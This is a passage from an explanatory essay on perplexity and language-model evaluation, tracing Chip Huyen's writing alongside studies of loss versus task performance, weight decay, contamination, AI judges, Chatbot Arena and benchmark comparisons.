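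Liu and colleagues linked the better models to flatter solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely change the loss. Models trained on real text don't get this close to the minimum, and people rarely train a model to do badly at other tasks. The study showed that a gap between loss and usefulness can exist, but not how large it is in practice.

### Fixing the training data

A much larger study found that loss is a good guide as long as the training data stays the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at various points in training. For each one they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions. The two were related by a curve:

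task loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are estimates of the lowest losses that models trained on the given data could reach, and K and κ are fitted to the results. Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings left the curve almost unchanged. So did replacing Llama's transformer design with Mamba, a quite different architecture. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect when loss was measured per byte. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot.

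Their results illustrate this for three Llama models of the same size, each trained on about 8 billion tokens from a different dataset.

| Training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted material (mixed sources) | 3.41 | 4.68 |

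The first two models predicted general text equally well, but the one trained on educational pages (FineWeb-Edu) did much better on the answers. The Pile model predicted text best but did worse on the answers than the FineWeb-Edu model. Mamba models trained on the same three collections came within 0.16 of the Llama models' answer losses.

Which training data is better depends on the task. Most of the average gap between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions, where their losses were 2.24 and 5.33. The C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense.

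Loss on the correct answer can also fall without accuracy rising, because a model can give the right answer more probability while still ranking a wrong one higher. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, one Mamba model's loss followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

### How many tasks improve predictably

Task scores do not always improve smoothly and predictably as loss falls, so researchers cannot always forecast a large model's score from those of smaller models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

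The 39% figure leaves out some tasks where lower perplexity helps. A task where scores stay at chance and then jump counts as unpredictable, even though the models with the lowest loss do best on it. Some of the irregularity also comes from how researchers set up the test. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were too similar, but it did show one in a group with a wider range of losses. CommonsenseQA showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which offered fewer answer choices.

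Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring perplexity can change the conclusion. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection, using a conversational question-answering test called CoQA. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do so when they measured it on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same. Huyen asks authors to report the unit and the context length, and this result is a good reason to choose the text used to measure perplexity with equal care.

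### The weight-decay experiments

Even with fixed data, choosing the model with the lowest loss can be a mistake. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (February 2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step and is usually 0.1. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.

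The clearest case is a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the amount usually considered the best use of computation. Its loss was 2.6088 with a weight decay of 0.1 (a perplexity of about 13.6), 2.6208 with 0.3 (about 13.7), and 2.7064 with 1.0 (about 15.0). After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, the two models with higher weight decay did noticeably better than the one with the lowest perplexity.

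Han and colleagues trained five groups of models. In four of them, the best weight decay for the reasoning tasks was higher than the best for loss, and in the fifth they were the same. Lower loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning, but they treat that correlation as suggestive because each group had at most ten models. They also found that higher weight decay generally made it easier for a simple classifier to identify sentiment and topic from a model's internal representations. That fits the 2022 experiments, in which models with the same loss differed in how useful their representations were.

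### Why the studies seem to disagree

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, called the pattern on fixed data the "perplexity-capability correspondence". They assumed that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, then checked this on two versions of the transformer with 4 million to 134 million parameters. On tasks easy enough for such small models, both versions followed a single trend. Lourie and colleagues concluded that loss "fully captures capability" when the data is fixed.

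The weight-decay results contradict that claim if "capability" includes what a model can do after fine-tuning. They are still consistent with the measurements behind the claim, because those were made under different conditions.

| | Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.033 or 0.1 | From below 0.1 to as high as 10 |
| When they tested the models | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
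| What they measured | Loss on the correct answer | Mostly whether the model's answers were correct |
| Tokens per parameter | Up to about 20 in the models they trained | 20 or 140 |

Fine-tuning is probably the most important difference. Models with equal loss assign similar probabilities overall, so it isn't surprising that they do about equally well at answering questions without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and how well that works depends on the model's internals. The range of weight decay could also matter, since 0.033 and 0.1 may be too close together to produce a visible effect. The two studies differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes.

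Huyen's caution about perplexity holds up best for the models she had in mind, such as BERT, which needed fine-tuning before they could do most tasks. Developers also train today's chatbots further after the text-prediction stage, so the problem remains.

### Why perplexity has lasted

Huyen was right that perplexity would survive. She called it simple and versatile, and pointed out that it applies to any system trained with cross-entropy, including those for translation and speech recognition. Cost has turned out to be another strong reason. According to the 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues, training one model with 1 billion parameters costs as much as training 1,024 models with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. Models that small fail at many tasks, but their loss is still informative. It follows a formula known as a scaling law:

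loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. ε is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Developers can use such a formula to compare two model designs before building a large version of either.

Lourie and colleagues had to try about 256 combinations of training settings at each size to get an accurate formula, and they saw no pattern with four. Estimates of ε also varied widely between samples, so they advise against picking a design by its predicted final loss. The method works for comparing models but not training data, because the relationship between loss and capability doesn't hold when the data changes. A developer choosing between datasets has to look at task scores, which often can't be predicted from small models.

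## Huyen's later writing on evaluation

Huyen wrote the 2019 article mainly for people who train language models. Her two later books are for people who build products with machine learning, and perplexity plays a much smaller part in them. *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022) is mostly about models that companies train themselves, such as fraud detectors. *AI Engineering*, which Huyen describes as a companion to that book, is about applications that use large ready-made models.

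The 2022 book grew out of lecture notes for a Stanford course. One chapter covers offline evaluation, which means testing a model before releasing it. Huyen recommends comparing the model with simple baselines, such as always guessing the most common answer. She also describes several tests of behaviour:

- Perturbation tests add noise to the inputs to see whether the predictions hold up.
- Invariance tests change something that shouldn't matter, such as a loan applicant's race, and check that the prediction stays the same.
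- Directional tests change something that should matter. A bigger plot of land shouldn't lower a house's predicted price.
- Calibration tests check that events the model calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.
- Slice-based tests score groups of users separately, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

In 2019, Huyen asked how anyone could judge a cross-entropy of 7 without knowing the best possible score. A baseline also helps people judge a score, by showing what a model can get with almost no skill.

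### The measures explained again

Huyen's *AI Engineering* (December 2024) has two chapters on evaluation. Chapter 3 explains entropy, cross-entropy and perplexity again. In her *Chapter Summaries*, she says she included them because many people she talked to found them confusing, which was also one of her reasons for writing the 2019 article. This time she covers bits-per-byte (BPB) and leaves out bits-per-word.

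Her example of BPB is misleading. She takes a model that needs 3 bits per character and assumes that each character occupies 7 bits, or 7/8 of a byte, which gives 3.43 BPB. ASCII codes are 7 bits long, but ordinary files store each one in a full 8-bit byte, as does UTF-8 for plain English. *Loss evaluation*, a page of software documentation, defines BPB in terms of UTF-8 bytes. By that measure the model scores 3 BPB, and Huyen's figure is 14% too high. In her 2019 Gradient article, she correctly treated 1,000 characters as roughly 1,000 bytes.

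Huyen also gives three rules for interpreting perplexity, listed in *AI Engineering Notes* (2025), a reader's summary of the chapter. More structured text has lower perplexity, a larger vocabulary raises perplexity, and a longer context lowers it. She tried to prove the rule about context in 2019. The rule about structure is a reason not to compare scores on different kinds of text. In HTML, for example, an opening tag makes a closing tag almost certain, while ordinary prose has few patterns that strict.

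The vocabulary rule holds mostly because perplexity is measured per token, and a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer, longer tokens. If a tokenizer split the earlier 1,200-bit passage into 200 tokens instead of 250, perplexity would rise from 28 to 64 even with equally good predictions.

The same reader adds that companies with closed models have stopped publishing perplexity. Outsiders generally can't calculate it either, because they would need the probability the model gave each token of the text. Many of the developers Huyen is writing for therefore can't use the measure on the models they pay for.

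### A citation that supports the footnote

In the book, Huyen writes that how well a model predicts text tends to correlate well with its performance on downstream tasks, and cites "Liu et al., 2023". A footnote adds that predictive skill doesn't fully explain downstream performance. The citation is almost certainly to *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, the study of models with equal loss but different downstream results. It came out in 2022 and appeared at a conference in 2023.

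That paper does mention a good correlation, but as the conventional wisdom that its experiments challenge. Its main finding is the one in Huyen's footnote. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) calls loss "poorly aligned with downstream capabilities" and cites the 2022 study in support.

Huyen's claim is still partly right. *LLMs on the Line*, published after her book, found that loss is a good guide when the training data stays the same. In 2019 she called indicators of downstream performance "often unreliable", but by 2024 she had become more confident in perplexity, based on a paper that also gives reasons for caution.

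### Memorised, duplicate and abnormal text

According to *Chapter 3*, an anonymous reader's notes on the book, Huyen suggests several uses for perplexity besides judging models. Low perplexity on a benchmark suggests that the model was trained on the questions, a problem called contamination. Developers can also leave out new training data with low perplexity, because the model has probably already learned similar material. Very high perplexity is a sign of gibberish or unusual ideas.

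A worked example in Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* shows how large the difference can be. If a model gives six words of a sentence a probability of 0.99 and two others 0.85 and 0.89, the perplexity is 1.043. A sentence the model had memorized would have probabilities like these. For "The fast black cat jumps over the lazy dog", Raschka supposes that four of the probabilities fall to between 0.05 and 0.65, which raises the perplexity to 2.419.

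Low perplexity doesn't prove contamination, though. By Huyen's rule that more structured text has lower perplexity, a benchmark in a rigid format could have low perplexity even if the model had never seen it. A better test is to compare the model's perplexity on the benchmark with its perplexity on newly written questions of the same kind. Filtering training data by perplexity also requires both a lower and an upper limit, because a developer who keeps all high-perplexity text to avoid duplicates will keep gibberish too.

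### Perplexity after post-training

Huyen warns that post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences, typically raises perplexity. The model is no longer learning to predict text in general. In one model with 253 million parameters, perplexity rose from 27.0 to 34.1 after fine-tuning on example answers, then to 34.3 after training on preferences, a total increase of about a third of a bit per token. This fits her warning, though we can't infer the size of the effect in today's chatbots from a model this small.

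The effect should also depend on the text. Post-training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers its developers want, so perplexity should fall on text that resembles those answers and rise on much other writing. A chatbot with a worse perplexity on Wikipedia than the model it came from may still be far more useful.

A model's perplexity before post-training can still be informative afterward. When researchers fine-tuned 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, the original models' perplexity predicted the results. But *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) reports that perplexity was misleading for predicting which of two variants of a 1-billion-parameter model would do better after fine-tuning. The measures it proposes instead cut the error rate by more than half.

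Both results can be right if perplexity distinguishes strong models from weak ones but not closely related models of the same size. Developers choosing between training methods usually have to compare closely related models.

### Scoring open-ended answers

A chatbot's answer can be good in many ways, and perplexity on a test text doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct or helpful. Most of chapter 3 covers methods that score the answers themselves.

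One can evaluate computer code by running it, which Huyen calls functional correctness. In HumanEval, a benchmark from OpenAI, a model writes short functions, such as one that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the benchmark runs them against test cases. The usual score is pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

The choice of k greatly affects a pass@k score. If a model solves a problem on 30% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Comparing one model's pass@1 with another's pass@10 is therefore much like comparing perplexity per character with perplexity per word. The main weakness of functional correctness is that it needs a result software can check, so it works for code and games but not for essays. Even for code, the tests can miss errors.

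Another approach is to compare an answer with reference answers that people have written. Exact matching works for short answers, such as the result of a sum. Lexical measures such as BLEU count overlapping words and phrases. Semantic measures convert both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compare the lists. For example, "What's up?" and "How are you?" share no words but have similar meanings. However, the reference set may not include every good answer. The *Chapter 3* notes add that BLEU doesn't correlate with whether code works, and that semantic scores depend on the model that converts the text.

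#### AI judges

AI judges don't need reference answers. A developer gives a language model the question, the answer and a set of criteria, and asks for a score. In tests on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time, while humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties, which makes agreement easier. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, AI judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with rankings from human votes. A high correlation between rankings is easier to achieve than agreement on single answers, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

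Huyen's main concern is that a score from an AI judge means little to someone who doesn't know which model and instructions produced it. The software tools MLflow, Ragas and LlamaIndex all offer a "faithfulness" score, but each uses its own instructions and scale. Judges may also score the same answer differently each time, and developers update them, so Huyen considers them unreliable for tracking an application over time.

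AI judges are also biased toward longer answers, the first of two answers, and their own answers. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge, and an early version of Claude's was 25% higher. Those models date from 2023, and current ones may behave differently. Adding examples to the instructions raised one judge's consistency from 65% to 77.5%.

Huyen also suggests using small models trained specifically to judge, which cost less to run. *Notes on 'AI Engineering' (Chip Huyen) chapter 3* (2025), another reader's summary, reports that these models can match GPT-4 in particular domains. *AI Engineering Notes* is less positive and mentions mixed results from internal research.

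#### Pairwise comparison

It is often easier to choose the better of two answers than to give either one a score. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks them to vote. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s:

P(A beats B) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

If A is three times as strong as B, it should win 75% of the time.

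The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of models. In January 2024, the site had 57 models and 244,000 votes, or about 153 votes for each of the 1,596 possible pairs. The *Chapter 3* notes call this low, and it is low for a single pair, because 153 votes leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. But each model took part in about 8,600 comparisons on average, and the Bradley–Terry model uses all of them. This only works if preferences are consistent, so that people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. That may not be true when different people vote on different questions.

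Pairwise comparison's main weakness is that it doesn't show whether either model is good enough. A model that wins 51% of its comparisons could be one of two excellent models or one of two poor ones. The *Chapter 3* notes also describe this kind of ranking as hard to game, which now looks too optimistic. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released to the public.

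### Choosing a model for an application

Chapter 4 covers how to use these methods. Huyen argues that public benchmarks can help developers rule out bad models but can't identify the best one for a particular application. Many models were probably trained on the benchmark questions, and leaderboard operators don't clearly explain how they select and combine benchmarks. She recommends that developers build a private leaderboard based on their own needs.

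Huyen also describes a problem with how Google compared models at its Gemini launch in December 2023. Google announced that Gemini Ultra had beaten ChatGPT on the MMLU exam questions, by 90.0% to 86.4%, but it had used a different method for each model. Gemini scored 83.7% and lost to ChatGPT when both received five examples. Huyen attributes Gemini's higher score to its having seen 32 examples, but the 32 in Google's notation is the number of answers the model generated for each question before settling on one. Google also reported a score of 87.3% for GPT-4 with that method, so Gemini still won when both models used it.

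More recent releases support Huyen's view of benchmarks. In *Lecture 12* of a course on post-training, Lambert discusses Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week in February 2026. Their benchmark scores were too close to show which one to use. People found the differences by using the models, especially on long tasks.

A private test needs enough examples to be informative. *Notes on 'AI Engineering' (Chip Huyen) chapter 4* (2025) reports that Huyen cites OpenAI's suggestion of 100 to 1,000. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 examples and 2.5 with 1,000, so the smaller test would often fail to distinguish between two good models. As in the 2022 book, Huyen also recommends scoring models separately for different groups of users.

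She wants developers to decide how they will evaluate an application before they build it, which she calls evaluation-driven development. The name comes from test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. *Chapter 4*, from the same anonymous reader, gives her reasoning that companies avoid applications with unclear returns, so the common ones have results that are easy to measure. Fraud detectors save a measurable amount of money, and people can run code to see if it works. But this approach favours whatever is easy to measure, even if something else would be more valuable.

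### The work of writing guidelines

Huyen has returned to these ideas in interviews. In October 2025, she said, "The goal of eval is to guide the product development" (quoted in Lenny Distilled's *AI Engineering 101 with Chip Huyen*, 2025).

In the 2026 SuperDataScience podcast *What's Left to Build When Software Is Free (with Chip Huyen)*, Huyen described asking companies whether it is worse to have no AI system or to have one without knowing whether it works. Some told her that their systems had saved or made a lot of money, but answered "We guess" when she asked how they knew.

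Much of the work goes into writing guidelines for AI judges. Huyen reported secondhand that some teams had spent 80% of their development time on this. The figure is consistent with the opening of her O'Reilly chapter, *Chapter 3. Evaluation Methodology*, which says that evaluation can take up most of the effort for some applications. People can often see that an answer is bad but find it hard to write down why. Huyen advises them to score some examples using only their own guidelines, or to have a colleague try it, since an AI judge probably can't follow guidelines that a person can't.

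Small details in the instructions can have large effects. One of Huyen's research tools kept focusing on companies' New York offices, and she suspected that the model was biased. The cause was an example in her instructions that mentioned New York, and the summaries improved after she removed it. Huyen wasn't discussing judges, but an example in a judge's guidelines could distort its scores in the same way.

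### How much the 2019 article anticipated

The clearest link between the article and Huyen's later work is her insistence on knowing how a score was produced. In 2019 she wanted authors to state the unit and the context length. In 2024 she wanted to know which model and instructions an AI judge used, and how many examples each model saw in a benchmark. She also kept her interest in Shannon. The page for her October 2025 interview in Lenny's Newsletter, *AI Engineering 101 with Chip Huyen (Nvidia, Stanford, Netflix)*, lists his 1951 paper among its references.

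Huyen also continued to believe that performance on real tasks matters more than perplexity, but this is weaker evidence of foresight because the view was already common by 2019. Speech researchers were checking perplexity against recognition errors in the 1990s, and the GLUE benchmark of language tasks came out in 2018. Huyen herself wrote in 2019 that researchers "often also evaluated" language models on downstream tasks. Raschka's book treats the distinction between intrinsic and task-based metrics as standard material.

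In 2019, Huyen presented the benchmarks GLUE, SuperGLUE and decaNLP as ways to measure what perplexity could not. By 2024, she was citing GLUE as an example of how quickly models outgrow benchmarks and warning readers about contamination. She had already complained in the 2019 article that extra metrics made models harder to compare, but she hadn't questioned whether the benchmarks themselves were trustworthy.

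The article also doesn't cover AI judges or human votes, and its downstream tasks are research benchmarks rather than products with users. Huyen had already tried something like an AI judge in 2017, when she used a language model to evaluate translations in a small project, according to a footnote in *AI Engineering*. She concluded at the time that she needed "a better language model".
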